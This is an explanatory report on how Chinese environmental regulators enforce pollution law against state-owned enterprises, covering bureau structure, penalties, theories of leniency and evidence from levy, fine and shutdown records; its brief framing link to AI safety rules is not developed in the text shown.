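# Environmental enforcement against state-owned enterprises in China, and what it suggests for AI safety rules

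## How pollution law is enforced in China and where state firms stand in it

The Chinese state owns many of the country's largest industrial polluters and runs the agencies that regulate them. A state-owned enterprise, or state firm, is a company that some level of Chinese government owns or controls. Researchers have long reported that environmental regulators are more lenient with state firms than with private ones. Since 2015, the central government has sent inspection teams to override officials who protect polluters. Safety rules for artificial intelligence could face the same problem wherever the Chinese state owns, directs or mainly funds the work.

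### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment (the environment ministry, called the Ministry of Environmental Protection from 2008 to 2018) sets China's national environmental standards. Provinces may fill gaps in the national quality standards or tighten them, but may not loosen them. These powers now rest on a single statute, whose English text appears in NPC Observer's *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The Code came into force on 15 August 2026 and has 1,242 articles, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Ecological and Environmental Code Comes into Force* (2026). It absorbed ten older laws, including the Environmental Protection Law, and Climate Change Laws of the World's *Ecological and Environmental Code* notes that they were repealed the same day. Nearly all the research on state firms therefore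 describes enforcement under laws that have since been repealed, though the Code keeps many of the powers in them.

Environmental bureaus in the provinces, cities and counties, rather than the ministry, do most of the daily enforcement. They inspect plants, collect charges and impose fines. (A Chinese "city" here is an administrative area that usually includes several counties.) For most of the period that researchers have studied, each bureau reported to two bodies. A city bureau, for example, reported to the provincial bureau and to the city government. Dialogue Earth's *The logic behind China's centralisation of environmental oversight* explains this arrangement with two Chinese terms. *Tiao* is the vertical line that joins offices with the same function, and *kuai* is the horizontal line that joins offices in the same place.

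City governments had more power over city environmental bureaus than provincial bureaus did, because they controlled the bureaus' money and staff. According to *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023), the provincial bureau supervised the city bureau, but the city government managed its finances and administration and could order it to treat particular firms leniently for the sake of growth. A bureau chief who punished the city's biggest taxpayer was therefore reducing the revenue of the government that paid the bureau's staff. Shen and colleagues add that part of the charges and fines polluters paid went back to the bureaus, many of which were short of funds, giving them some reason to prefer a polluter that kept paying to one that cleaned up.

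In September 2016 the Party and government leadership issued guidelines under which the provincial bureau would become the city bureau's main manager and allocate its budget, although Shen and colleagues point out that the city government kept a smaller share of control. Zheng (2016) reported in *Structure reshuffled to benefit environment* that twelve provinces had started pilots and that the plan was to cover the whole country by 2020. County bureaus became branches of the city bureau instead of departments of the county government. Under the Code, these branches may inspect plants and impose penalties in their own name.

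The reform addresses the pressure that a mayor or county head can put on the local environmental bureau. It does much less about pressure from a firm whose owner ranks above the provincial government. A study of fines in 2005 or 2014 covers bureaus that still depended on the local government for their pay, so its results may not apply to the present structure.

### The penalties

A bureau can choose among increasingly severe measures. The terms below come from the text of the Code that NPC Observer hosts, except for the levy, which no longer exists.

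| Measure | Terms | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution levy; since 2018 an environmental protection tax | A charge on discharges | Bureaus collected the levy |
| Fine | 100,000 to 1 million yuan for discharges above the standard | Bureau |
| Daily fine | The original fine again for every day the violation goes on | Bureau, after a follow-up inspection |
| Restriction or suspension of production | For the plant to correct the fault | Bureau |
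| Closure | For serious cases | Bureau, with a government's approval |
| Detention | 5 to 15 days for the individuals responsible | Police, on referral from the bureau |

Much of the early evidence on state firms consists of levy records. *Incomplete Enforcement of Pollution Regulation* (Wang, Mamingi and colleagues, 2003) describes how the levy worked. It went nationwide in 1982, after three years of trials. The central government set the rates, and the local bureau calculated what each plant owed. For wastewater, the bureau calculated a charge for every pollutant above the legal limit, but the plant paid only the charge for the pollutant that exceeded its limit by the most. A firm that invested in pollution control could get up to 80% of its payment back as a subsidy.

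The levies were small. In 1996 the bureaus collected four billion yuan from about half a million firms, or roughly 8,000 yuan each (a little under 1,000 US dollars at the exchange rate Wang and colleagues use). Bureaus had the legal authority to assess the full levy but lacked the power to collect it, so they bargained, and some firms paid everything they owed while others paid a fraction.

Before 2015, a firm that refused to stop an illegal discharge received a single fine (Beijing Review, 2014) and could find it cheaper to pay and keep polluting. The revised Environmental Protection Law, in force from 1 January 2015, introduced a daily fine with no upper limit, which the Code keeps. The bureau fines the plant, orders it to correct the fault, and later returns to check. If the discharge continues, the bureau may add the original fine again for each day, counting from the day after the order.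 If the first fine is 500,000 yuan and the inspector finds the plant still discharging on the twentieth day, the firm owes a further 10 million yuan. Hu Jianmin, a vice-president of the state-owned power company China Huaneng, admitted to Beijing Review that companies might feel the pressure.

The bureau cannot impose two of the heavier measures, closure and detention, on its own. It can restrict or suspend production by itself, but closing a plant requires approval from the competent level of government, which may be the same government that relies on the plant for jobs and tax. Detention requires the police. It applies to individuals and is meant for cases of evasion, such as hidden drains or falsified monitoring data, and cases where a firm keeps discharging without a permit after an order to stop.

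These provisions set the same penalty ranges for state and private firms, so any leniency has to come from how officials use them. Officials have wide discretion over whether to inspect, whether to record a violation, where in a tenfold range to set the fine, and whether to return to start the daily count. The Code places some checks on this discretion. A higher-level department may impose a penalty that a lower one should have imposed but did not, and officials who conceal a violation or fail to order a legally required suspension face a demerit, demotion or, in serious cases, dismissal. Even when officials treat firms equally, the same fine affects a large firm less. A million yuan is a serious sum for a small private dye works but hardly noticeable to a national oil company, for which the daily fine and suspension are the only significant financial threats.

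### What continuous monitoring added

Until the last decade or so, the ministry relied largely on the local bureau for information about a plant's emissions. An automatic monitoring system had existed since 2004, but only officials and the firms themselves received its readings. In 2013 the ministry launched a much more open programme. Shen and colleagues report that it put sensors on the smokestacks of around 30,000 plants, which account for over 75% of China's industrial emissions. The sensors measure particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and the hourly figures must be published on provincial websites in real time. To discourage tampering, the ministry required outside contractors to install the equipment and firms to keep cameras running beside it. It also used algorithms to flag odd readings and called for a site check at least once a month.

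The ministry could now see that a plant in a distant city had broken its limit on a given day, but it still had little view of how the local bureau responded. The bureau had to verify the violation before acting on it, had discretion over what to do next, and reported its own enforcement upwards with little independent checking. A plant could therefore appear in the ministry's data as a repeat violator and go unpunished.

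### State firms, their owners and their managers

The most important distinction among state firms is which government they answer to. Local state firms belong to a province, city or county, while central state firms answer to the national government, wherever their plants are. Before the reform, a city that owned a steelworks also paid the environmental bureau that regulated it. If a central firm owns the steelworks, the city may want the jobs and taxes but cannot instruct the management.

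The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) holds the state's shares in most central firms and acts as their owner. The government set it up in 2003 to combine powers that had been split among half a dozen agencies. According to Liu (2025), in *Eldest Sons of the Republic*, mergers reduced the number of firms under SASAC from 189 at the start to 98 by March 2018. Brødsgaard and Beck (2021), in *Big Business and Cadre Management in China*, put the firms' combined workforce at 13.6 million. The firms include the national oil companies and the big power generators, so a good part of China's heaviest pollution comes from their plants.

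The managers of central state firms are Party officials as well as executives. For the most important firms, the Party's Central Organisation Department, which handles senior appointments across the political system, chooses the chairman and the general manager. SASAC has more say over the heads of the remaining firms. It also assesses the firms' performance every year, and Liu describes the results as a crucial basis for pay and appointments. Eaton and Kostka (2017), in *Central Protectionism in China*, stress that the environment ministry has no part in these evaluations, which leaves it with little influence over the managers. SASAC added energy saving and emission cuts to its criteria in 2010, but Eaton and Kostka judged that profit and scale still counted for far more. They call the resulting protection of polluters "central protectionism".

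A successful state-firm manager can move into government. Miao Wei ran the carmaker Dongfeng, became Party secretary of the city of Wuhan in 2005, and by 2010 was minister of industry and information technology. *State-Owned Enterprises and Elite Circulation in China* (Brødsgaard, 2013) reports that one in five provincial governors and vice-governors had worked in a big state firm. Managers also move to SASAC. Its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, had earlier worked at the coal company Shenhua and the oil company Sinopec, according to Yicai Global's *State Grid GM Is Named Deputy Head of China's SASAC*. The prospect of promotion might push managers to obey environmental rules, since the Party can reward obedience. But a local official dealing with the head of a state firm may be dealing with a future superior.

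### Administrative rank

China ranks its public offices and the heads of many state firms in a single hierarchy. Ministers and provincial governors share the same rank, followed by vice-ministers and vice-governors, then bureau heads, then division heads, who are at county level. An office can rarely compel a body of equal or higher rank, so it usually has to ask, or find someone more senior to ask on its behalf.

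Sources disagree about how high the central firms rank in this hierarchy. According to Eaton and Kostka, the heads of 54 of about 120 central firms held full ministerial rank in 2010. Other accounts describe a top tier of about the same size but place it one grade lower, at vice-ministerial rank. Liu puts 50 of the 98 central firms of March 2018 at that rank and the other 48 at bureau level. Brødsgaard and Beck give vice-ministerial rank to the heads of the 46 firms whose leaders the Central Organisation Department manages. The lower grade is probably right, because those two studies examine the appointment system itself, whereas Eaton and Kostka mention their figure in passing and take it from earlier work.

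The exact rank of the biggest state firms matters in Beijing. The environment ministry has had full ministerial rank since 2008 at the latest, so it is either their equal or one step above them. Even a higher formal rank may not help the ministry much. Officials in Beijing told Eaton and Kostka that the standing of these firms' executives still got in the way of impartial enforcement. In the provinces, the firms outrank the environmental bureaus either way. A provincial bureau is one department of a provincial government, and the head of a top central firm ranks with that government's vice-governors. City and county bureaus rank lower still. The managers of individual refineries and power stations don't share the group head's rank, but they take orders from the group rather than the mayor.

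Central inspections are an attempt to get around both local dependence and rank. Since 2015, teams with the authority of the Party centre and the State Council (China's cabinet) have inspected provinces, ministries and central state firms. The Code now gives the system a basis in statute, including a second tier of inspections run by the provinces.

### Three separate claims

Writing on this subject often conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first, that state firms pollute more than private ones, is about emissions. It could be true even if every regulator were fair, because state firms are concentrated in power, oil and steel, so a useful comparison has to match plants by industry and size.

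Punishing state firms less would mean giving a state plant a lighter penalty than a private plant that exceeds the same limit by the same margin. Counting fines does not show whether this happens, because a firm with few fines may commit few violations or may be protected from punishment.

Comparing the conduct of state firms before and after central inspections does not show whether those firms had been treated leniently. Inspections might cut emissions at state plants that had never received leniency, because they frighten all firms, and they might also fail to change the conduct of firms that had received a great deal of it.

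## Theories of why regulators would go easier on state firms

Most explanations build on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime. In this model, a firm compares what it gains by breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. *Executive Accountability Systems and the Environmental Violations of State-Owned Enterprises in China* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2025) uses the model to argue that firms pollute illegally where compliance is expensive and the expected penalty is low. Researchers disagree about why the expected penalty would be lower for a state firm, or why its managers would mind it less. Some expect the opposite, because the manager of a state firm has a political career to lose.

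### Bargaining

Wang and colleagues model the pollution levy as a negotiation in which the bureau tries to collect as much of the assessed charge as it can and the plant tries to keep its costs down. The outcome is the amount the plant pays divided by the amount it owes under the national formula. If this ratio is 0.6, the plant has negotiated away 40% of its bill.

A plant should have more bargaining power if it employs many workers, because it can warn of layoffs, or if it makes little profit, because it can argue that the full charge would ruin it. State ownership should also help, since a state plant's regulator, owner and manager may all work for the same government, which gives the plant easier access to decision-makers. Complaints from residents should weaken a plant's position. Wang and colleagues tested these predictions on levy data from Zhenjiang, a city in Jiangsu province.

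Only the access to decision-makers comes from state ownership itself. A large private employer can threaten layoffs too, so lenient treatment of state firms might reflect how many people they employ. In Shen and colleagues' version of the theory, a firm's bargaining power depends on how much it contributes to the local economy compared with other firms in the same city, regardless of who owns it. A private steelworks that produced a fifth of a city's industrial output would then get the same leniency as a state-owned one that produced as much. Fang and Ren's study fits this view. It found that city leaders with expertise in environmental protection had less effect on economically important firms than on others.

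Eaton and Kostka point out that some central state firms also provide essential services such as electricity, which may give local officials a reason not to provoke them.

### Collusion

The bureau gives way to the plant in a negotiation, and it may also mislead the ministry on the plant's behalf. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an organisation with three levels: an agent who does the work, a supervisor who observes the agent, and a principal who relies on the supervisor's report. In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer samples them and reports how many are faulty.

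If the principal can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, the principal can get truthful reports by paying the engineer a flat salary, which removes any reason to lie, and paying the worker according to the report. This fails once the worker can secretly reward the engineer, because the worker gains from a good report and can share the gain. In the extreme case, where the principal sees only that the parts have arrived, the reports are useless and the principal would do better not to hire an engineer.

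The secret reward is rarely cash, because cash could serve as evidence of the deal. Tirole's examples include jobs after leaving office, votes, the absence of strikes and a willingness to take the blame for an official's mistakes.

In China, the ministry is the principal and the city bureau is the supervisor that knows what the plant is doing. Shen and colleagues apply the model one level higher, with the provincial bureau as supervisor and the city bureau as agent, so provincial officials can also cover for the city. They cite the central government's 2015 decision to let provinces approve the environmental assessments of new coal projects. Provinces across the country approved them in large numbers to get cheap power and growth, and the central government later had to halt new projects and suspend some already under way.

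Tirole suggests that state-owned firms are especially prone to collusion. Shareholders watch a private firm directly, whereas officials watch a public firm on behalf of citizens who know very little about it. The officials can tolerate waste and protect jobs, and the firm can offer votes, labour peace and later employment in return. Tirole calls these conclusions tentative and draws mainly on French experience. Votes matter much less in China, but the other favours are available. Private firms can also offer officials jobs, so the theory implies that collusion is easier for state firms but not exclusive to them.

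Tirole's remedies for collusion include bypassing the supervisor, using outside auditors, moving officials often so they don't form lasting ties, and replacing discretion with fixed rules. Central inspections bypass the local bureau. If collusion is the main problem, recorded violations should jump when an outside team arrives, even at plants whose behaviour has not changed.

### The soft budget constraint

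The Hungarian economist János Kornai first set out the idea of a soft budget constraint in 1976. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects the state to cover its losses, which gives it less reason to avoid them. Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare it with other commitment problems in economics. A government may announce that it will not rescue a firm, but a rescue can look better than layoffs once the firm is about to fail, and the managers know this in advance. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, objects to limiting the concept to bailouts of loss-making socialist firms.

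The state might cover a state firm's fines, like its other costs, through a subsidy, a cheap loan or a lower demand for profit. This explains why a state firm might ignore a penalty, but not why a regulator would impose a smaller one. Even if a bureau fined state and private plants equally, only the private plants might clean up.

Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier (2020), in *New Evidence on the Soft Budget Constraint*, tested whether state firms respond less to pollution targets. In 1998 the central government had singled out 175 cities with acid rain or severe sulphur dioxide pollution, and from 2006 it gave them clear targets for cutting emissions. Using data for 2002 to 2007, they found that industries dominated by state firms responded 42% less to the targets than other industries. They attribute the gap to soft budgets, but say state firms also have more bargaining power over pollution charges,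 which could produce the same gap. They also compared industries by their share of state firms rather than comparing individual plants.

### Several goals, unequally measured

Someone with several tasks tends to concentrate on those that superiors can measure and reward. A mayor's superiors can easily compare growth figures across cities, while the harm from a refinery's emissions is harder to measure and may fall on a neighbouring city. Eaton and Kostka apply similar reasoning to the managers of central state firms, since SASAC's evaluation criteria favour profit and scale. They add that protection by central and local officials often overlaps, as when a manager pursues growth to satisfy SASAC and the mayor overlooks the pollution to protect jobs.

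This theory better explains why officials would be lenient than why managers would be careless. Private owners also want profit, and a fine reduces profit whoever owns the plant. To explain why state managers would do worse than private ones, the theory would have to include some further pressure on them, such as a reward for the size of their firms.

If measurement is the problem, changing what superiors measure should change officials' behaviour. In 2006 the government made pollution targets part of the evaluation of local officials. Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier found that sulphur dioxide emissions in the 175 cities rose 38% between 2001 and 2005 and fell 15% between 2006 and 2010. However, emissions in the other cities also fell, by 11%, although their target was only 4%, so nationwide causes probably explain much of the improvement. Fang and Ren add a little support with their finding that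 politicians with environmental expertise had less effect in their second terms, which would make sense if officials work hardest on pollution while it can still help their careers.

### Obedience

The opposing theory is that state managers obey more readily because they hope for promotion. Eaton and Kostka acknowledge this incentive but argue that weak regulators and SASAC's priorities outweigh it in central state firms.

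Liu and colleagues studied a reform that greatly raised the personal stakes for state-firm executives. In 2016 the State Council called for a system that would hold them liable for life for irregular operations and bad investments. Penalties range from public criticism and pay cuts to dismissal and a ban from the industry. Provinces and cities adopted the system at different times, so Liu and colleagues could use difference-in-differences, comparing the change at firms the system already covered with the change at firms it covered later or not at all. Their data were 6,718 yearly observations of listed companies in heavily polluting industries from 2013 to 2021.

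The reform lowered a firm's chance of committing a violation in a given year by 2.8 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance in the sample was 4.8%. The effect was not significant in the year of adoption but appeared from the following year. Executives seem to respond when they personally have something to lose. The result also suggests that the hope of promotion had not been enough before the reform. Because Liu and colleagues counted violations that environmental bureaus had disclosed, some of the fall could reflect less disclosure rather than cleaner plants.

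Compliance may also depend on which level of government a firm is trying to please. *Not all political ties are the same* finds that, among 6,758 private Chinese firms, ties to high levels of government reduce pollution, while ties to low levels increase it. If state ownership works the same way, firms owned by the central government should pollute less than those owned by local governments.

### An invented example: switching off the scrubber

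*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) explains why a coal power plant might want to switch off its scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from its waste gas. A working scrubber removes nearly all the sulphur dioxide, but it uses labour and energy. The gas is invisible, and regulators find it hard to tell when a plant has stopped running its scrubber.

The plant in this example is invented, as are all the figures. It saves 600,000 yuan a month by switching off its scrubber. If the bureau punishes it, the plant pays a fine of 500,000 yuan and three daily fines of the same size, or 2 million yuan in total. In an ordinary month, there is a 50% chance that the bureau confirms the violation and a 20% chance that it then imposes the penalty. The expected penalty is:

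0.5 × 0.2 × 2,000,000 = 200,000 yuan

The plant comes out 400,000 yuan ahead on average, so it leaves the scrubber off. Now a central inspection team arrives. The chance of confirming the violation rises to 80% and the chance of a penalty after that to 90%:

0.8 × 0.9 × 2,000,000 = 1,440,000 yuan

While the team is there, the expected penalty is more than the plant saves by switching off its scrubber, so the plant runs it. When the team leaves, the expected penalty drops back to 200,000 yuan and the plant switches the scrubber off again. This return of pollution towards its earlier level is called reversion.

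Suppose instead that the state covers 70% of any fine. The plant's expected cost from fines falls to 60,000 yuan in an ordinary month and 432,000 yuan in an inspection month. Both are less than the 600,000 yuan it costs to run the scrubber, so the plant leaves it off even during an inspection. With these figures, an inspection no longer gives the plant enough reason to run the scrubber once the state covers more than about 58% of the fine.

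Each theory changes a different number:

| Theory | What changes | Expected penalty, ordinary month (yuan) | Expected penalty, inspection month (yuan) | Scrubber, ordinary month | Scrubber, inspection month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | Nothing | 200,000 | 1,440,000 | Off | On |
| Bargaining | The plant talks the penalty down to 1 million yuan | 100,000 | 720,000 | Off | On |
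| Collusion | In ordinary months, the chance of a penalty for a confirmed violation falls from 20% to 5% | 50,000 | 1,440,000 | Off | On |
| Soft budget constraint | The state covers 70% of the fine | 60,000 | 432,000 | Off | Off |
| Several goals | The saving is worth 900,000 yuan to the manager | 200,000 | 1,440,000 | Off | On |
| Obedience | A penalty also costs the manager a promotion worth 10 million yuan | 1,200,000 | 8,640,000 | On | On |

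If pollution fell sharply during an inspection and then returned to its earlier level, that would therefore be evidence against obedience and a very soft budget as explanations. It would not show whether bargaining, collusion or unequal goals was the cause, or even that the plant had received special treatment. The example also shows why personal liability might work where fines fail. If the state covers 70% of the fine but the manager still loses the promotion, the expected loss in an ordinary month is 1,060,000 yuan, so the manager keeps the scrubber on.

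### Telling the theories apart

Penalty records can distinguish between some of the theories. If plants bargain, the bureau should assess the full fine and the plant should pay only part of it. Under collusion, smokestack sensors should record violations that the bureau did not punish. If the budget constraint is soft, state and private plants should receive similar fines but respond differently to them. If the cause is how superiors judge officials, leniency should shrink when the promotion criteria change, even if the fines and the firms' owners stay the same.

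The most useful comparison is between plants that differ in only one of three respects: state ownership, size, or the level of government that owns them. If regulators are lenient with large private plants but not with small state ones, that would favour bargaining over any theory about state ownership. Li and Chan (2016), in *Who Pollutes?*, used a 2006 survey of more than 1,000 industrial firms in 12 cities. They found that small and medium state firms spent less on pollution control than private and foreign firms and were less likely to meet national standards, but that the largest state firms did as well as their private and foreign counterparts. This pattern is hard to explain by size or ownership alone. Obedience could explain it, if the heads of the largest firms have the best careers to protect. However, the survey covered only the firms' conduct and did not include their penalties.

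The theories differ on which level of government's firms should get the most leniency. City-owned plants should get the most if cities protect the firms whose profits they receive, but central firms should get the most if leniency comes from a firm's rank and its distance from local control. Karplus and Wu found that after inspections ended, pollution returned sooner around power plants owned by provincial or national bodies than around other plants, and that plant size did not explain the difference. This counts against the idea that firms closer to Beijing are more obedient, although the study groups provincial firms with central ones. The 2016 reform of the city bureaus offers another test. If the bureaus' dependence on local government caused the leniency, then leniency towards city-owned plants should shrink where the reform has taken effect.

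## Records of levies, fines and shutdowns

If state plants negotiate lower pollution charges, the discount should appear in an environmental bureau's accounts, which record both the charge and the payment. Researchers could measure discounts on the pollution levy without judging how serious an offence was, because the levy followed a national formula. Fines and shutdowns follow no such formula, so records of them are much harder to interpret.

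### Levy payments in Zhenjiang

Wang and colleagues gathered records for 1993 to 1997 from several hundred plants in Zhenjiang, an industrial city of about three million people. Of the 640 plants in the 1997 data, 26% were state firms. Most of the others were collectively owned, meaning they belonged to a local community such as a township or village.

Wang and colleagues compared the share of the water levy paid by plants with different types of owner, allowing for each plant's industry, profits, discharges, spending on pollution control and several other factors. State plants paid a smaller share than private plants, by 6.1 percentage points using one measure of water pollution and 7.3 using another. Both gaps are statistically significant.

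Other figures in the same study make this discount look less striking. On average, plants paid about 96% of what they owed, so most can't have bargained very successfully. The share varied so much from plant to plant that some must have paid more than they owed for the year, perhaps to clear old debts. A plant that paid late could then look like one that had won a discount.

Collectively owned plants received a larger discount than state plants, at 8.4 points in one version and 12.0 in the other. Joint ventures also seem to have paid less than private firms, although the evidence is weaker. The main difference in Zhenjiang was therefore between private firms and all the others. This fits the idea that access to local officials lowers what a firm pays, but it doesn't suggest that state ownership has a special effect.

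In this one city, state plants seem to have paid a smaller share of their bills than private plants did, and they discharged less relative to the legal standard. Wang and colleagues call these discharge estimates indicative rather than definitive.

The study gives mixed support to the bargaining theory behind it. Plants that had faced complaints, accidents or conflicts with their neighbours paid 5 to 7 points more, roughly enough to cancel the state discount. But the number of workers dropped out of the model when Wang and colleagues narrowed it to the factors that mattered, so the threat of layoffs does not seem to have reduced what plants paid by much. They also conclude that firms in financial trouble bargain harder, but the estimate for profit per worker is not statistically significant in either version of the model.

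The ownership result comes from about 380 of the 1,953 yearly records for which Wang and colleagues knew the share paid. A bigger problem is that the amount owed depended on discharge figures that the plants reported and the bureau checked. A bureau that wanted to help a state plant could accept too low a figure. The plant would then pay 100% of a small bill and appear fully compliant in the study.

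### Levies across the country

Wang and Wheeler (2005), in *Financial incentives and endogenous enforcement in China's pollution levy system*, used data on about 3,000 of China's largest polluters in 1993. They calculated the price each plant paid for its pollution by dividing its levy by its total discharges, weighting each pollutant by its official charge rate. For water polluters, the price ranged from less than 0.01 yuan per kilogram for the lowest-paying 5% to more than 2.8 yuan for the highest-paying 5%. Some of this range comes from the levy formula, which charged more for discharges further above the limit.

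Heavy pollution raises a plant's levy, and a high levy discourages pollution, so Wang and Wheeler estimated the two effects together. State ownership was associated with a significantly lower levy on air pollution but not on water pollution, although state-owned plants did get a discount on the water levy in Zhenjiang.

The air result is fragile because state firms made up about 94% of the 576 plants in that analysis, leaving only about 35 for comparison. Wang and Wheeler also excluded plants that paid no levy, because they could not calculate a price for them. The excluded plants were about a tenth of the water polluters and just under half of the air polluters. Many may have met the standard, but the exclusion would also remove any state plant whose bureau had excused it from the levy entirely.

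Wang and Wheeler found that plants supervised by a national agency paid lower levies than others, significantly so for water. They had expected this because they reasoned that local bureaus have less power over plants outside their immediate jurisdiction. However, a plant under national supervision did not necessarily belong to a central state firm.

The study is also evidence against a very soft budget constraint. When the levy per unit was 1% higher, plants discharged about 1.1% less water pollution and 0.65% less air pollution. Nearly all these plants were state-owned, and their managers would have had no reason to respond if they had expected the state to cover every charge. State firms could still respond less than private ones, as Maurel and Pernet-Coudrier found for pollution targets, but this sample has too few private firms to tell.

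Data for 2004 extend the comparison to unlisted entrepreneurial firms, some of which were partly owned by the state. Among firms that paid a levy that year, those with state ownership paid less relative to their total assets. The gap was smaller in more developed provinces, perhaps because officials there had less need to make concessions for the sake of growth and jobs. But a firm can have a low ratio of levy to assets because the bureau favours it, because it pollutes little, or because it owns a lot of property. The 2004 data are therefore weaker evidence of leniency than the Zhenjiang figures, which compare each payment with the amount due.

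### Fines since 2015

Bureaus have imposed far more penalties since the revised Environmental Protection Law took effect. A ministry official quoted by China Daily put the total since 2015 at roughly 1.3 million cases and 86 billion yuan in fines. The average fine was therefore about 66,000 yuan per case, well below the current minimum of 100,000 yuan for discharging pollutants above the standard. This suggests that many of the cases involved lesser offences.

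Fines for minor offences have also caused resentment. According to Caixin Global's *China Revises Environmental Code to Correct Excessive Fines* (2025), legislators revised the draft Code after complaints that fines had been disproportionate since the 2015 law. If private firms are smaller on average, fines could hurt them more even where every bureau applied the same scale to all firms.

Bureaus do fine central state firms, sometimes repeatedly. China Daily, citing central inspectors' findings, reported that subsidiaries of China Minmetals, a central mining and metals group, had received more than 120 penalties in 11 provincial-level regions since 2015. It also reported that Baotou Aluminum, which belongs to the Aluminum Corporation of China, had received 126 since 2013. Local officials penalized these firms despite their rank, but the violations continued. Recorded fines may also go unpaid.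 The inspectors found that a central firm's subsidiary in Shenyang had refused to pay 2.2 million yuan for nine penalties and had tried to pass the punishment to a third party.

### The shutdown count and its missing denominator

In 2016, provincial and city bureaus across China reported 46,206 penalty cases, the vast majority of them against private firms. In 963 cases, the bureau shut the business down temporarily or permanently. Private companies accounted for 759 of these shutdowns and individual businesses, which are mostly very small, for another 129, together 92.2% of the total. State firms accounted for 6.2%, or about 60.

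These numbers seem to show that bureaus single out private business, but checking this requires dividing the shutdowns of state and private firms by the number of firms in each group that a bureau could have shut down. The table does this for a hypothetical total of 100,000 polluting firms, using three guesses at how many belong to the state. A different total would change the rates but not the ratio between them.

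| State firms as a share of all polluting firms | State shutdowns per 1,000 state firms | Private shutdowns per 1,000 private firms | Which firms face the higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 ÷ 2,000 = 30 per 1,000 | 888 ÷ 98,000 = 9.1 per 1,000 | State firms, by 3.3 times |
| 6.3% | 60 ÷ 6,300 = 9.5 per 1,000 | 888 ÷ 93,700 = 9.5 per 1,000 | Neither |
| 20% | 60 ÷ 20,000 = 3 per 1,000 | 888 ÷ 80,000 = 11.1 per 1,000 | Private firms, by 3.7 times |

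The same 963 shutdowns could therefore mean that bureaus were harsher on state firms, harsher on private firms, or even-handed. A low state share is quite possible because China has many small private workshops. In 2017, officials in Zhejiang province alone made 47,000 of them correct their faults, or "rectified" them, in the official term.

A count of firms also gives a small dye works the same weight as a steel plant. State firms account for half of China's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Leutert and Zhu (2026). If their share of other pollution is similar, they caused about half the harm but received only 6.2% of the shutdowns. Heavy protection could explain that gap, but so could the poorer pollution controls that small plants often have. A fair regulator who closed the plants that polluted most per unit of output would also close many small private firms and few large state ones.

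The best denominator would be the number of offences serious enough to justify a shutdown. If state firms committed about 6% of those offences, the bureaus treated them like other firms, regardless of the number or size of state firms. The 2016 count does not include the number of such offences.

### Closures that do not depend on a violation

A more useful denominator exists for another kind of closure, in which Chinese officials shut or cut back a whole category of factories without checking which of them broke the rules. *Clean Air at What Cost?* (Van der Kamp 2017) calls this "blunt force regulation". In one form of it, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered local governments from 2010 to reduce capacity in polluting industries, and cities published yearly lists of the firms that had to cut production and by how much. Between 2010 and 2015 these orders covered 269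 of 283 cities and about 1.2 billion tons of capacity.

Van der Kamp compared the lists with other official lists, which name each city's largest polluters. These polluters produce at least 65% of a city's industrial emissions, but they made up only 362 of the 5,447 firms that had to cut production. In 149 cities, none of them received an order. In the other 134, they contributed an average of 25% of the tonnage cut.

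State firms made up about 23% of the 362 large polluters that received orders. They made up about 51% of all the large polluters on the official lists, leaving out industries such as power that the programme did not cover. The relative risk follows from these shares:

(77 ÷ 49) ÷ (23 ÷ 51) ≈ 3.5

Large polluters outside state ownership were thus about three and a half times as likely to receive an order as large state-owned ones. This is much better evidence of unequal treatment than the 2016 count, because it compares large polluters with other large polluters. There could still be other explanations. The programme officially aimed to eliminate outdated capacity, and the state plants may have had newer equipment or belonged to industries with less of it to cut.

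An official at the state planning agency in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, told van der Kamp that private firms had been the main targets in the local cement industry because closing them carried less risk of unrest. Their workers were mostly temporary and could be expected to look for jobs elsewhere, while state firms' employees had formal contracts and a right to compensation. In Luquan, a county in the same area, only one of the 35 cement factories closed in 2013 and 2014 was a state firm, and it was the only one reported to have compensated its workers.

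As with the bargaining theory, this reasoning would also protect a private company whose workers had proper contracts.

Many of the firms that closed had little chance to save themselves by complying. In 2014, officials in Wei county, Hebei, gave 77 factories a hundred days to demolish and replace coal-fired furnaces that were below a certain size. Factories with larger furnaces received subsidies to upgrade. In 2013, the government of Anhui province ordered every fireworks manufacturer to close, including those that followed the rules. Twenty-four owners sued, and a court ruled that the order was illegal.

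Officials do sometimes shut down large firms. In February 2015, national inspectors found major violations at 13 of the 15 biggest companies in Linyi, a city in Shandong province. In response, the city halted production at 57 of its largest factories. At midnight it cut power to an entire industrial park, which also stopped factories that regulators had confirmed as compliant. A senior local official later estimated that the campaign had eliminated 60,000 jobs.

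The closures, though crude, seem to have worked better than fines. Van der Kamp used satellite readings to measure how sulphur dioxide changed between 2010–2012 and 2013–2015. It fell more in cities with larger forced cuts, while the number of penalties made no significant difference. The penalty figures were available only by province, so they are only a rough guide to what happened in each city. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a large number of fines as a sign of effective enforcement.

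VoxChina's *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* describes a similar imbalance in the economic effects of environmental rules. Regulation raised productivity partly by driving some firms out of business and pushing others to upgrade, and these changes were concentrated among private firms. This could be because regulators enforced the rules more strictly against private firms, or because state firms have soft budget constraints and may survive losses even under equally strict rules.

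### What penalty records leave out

Officials can use a blanket closure to avoid leaving a record of individual violations. In the interview *Clean Air at What Cost?* (Goron 2023), van der Kamp recalled a local official who considered this an advantage. When monitoring catches one firm, superiors investigate which official failed to stop it. Officials avoid that investigation by presuming that every firm is guilty and closing them all.

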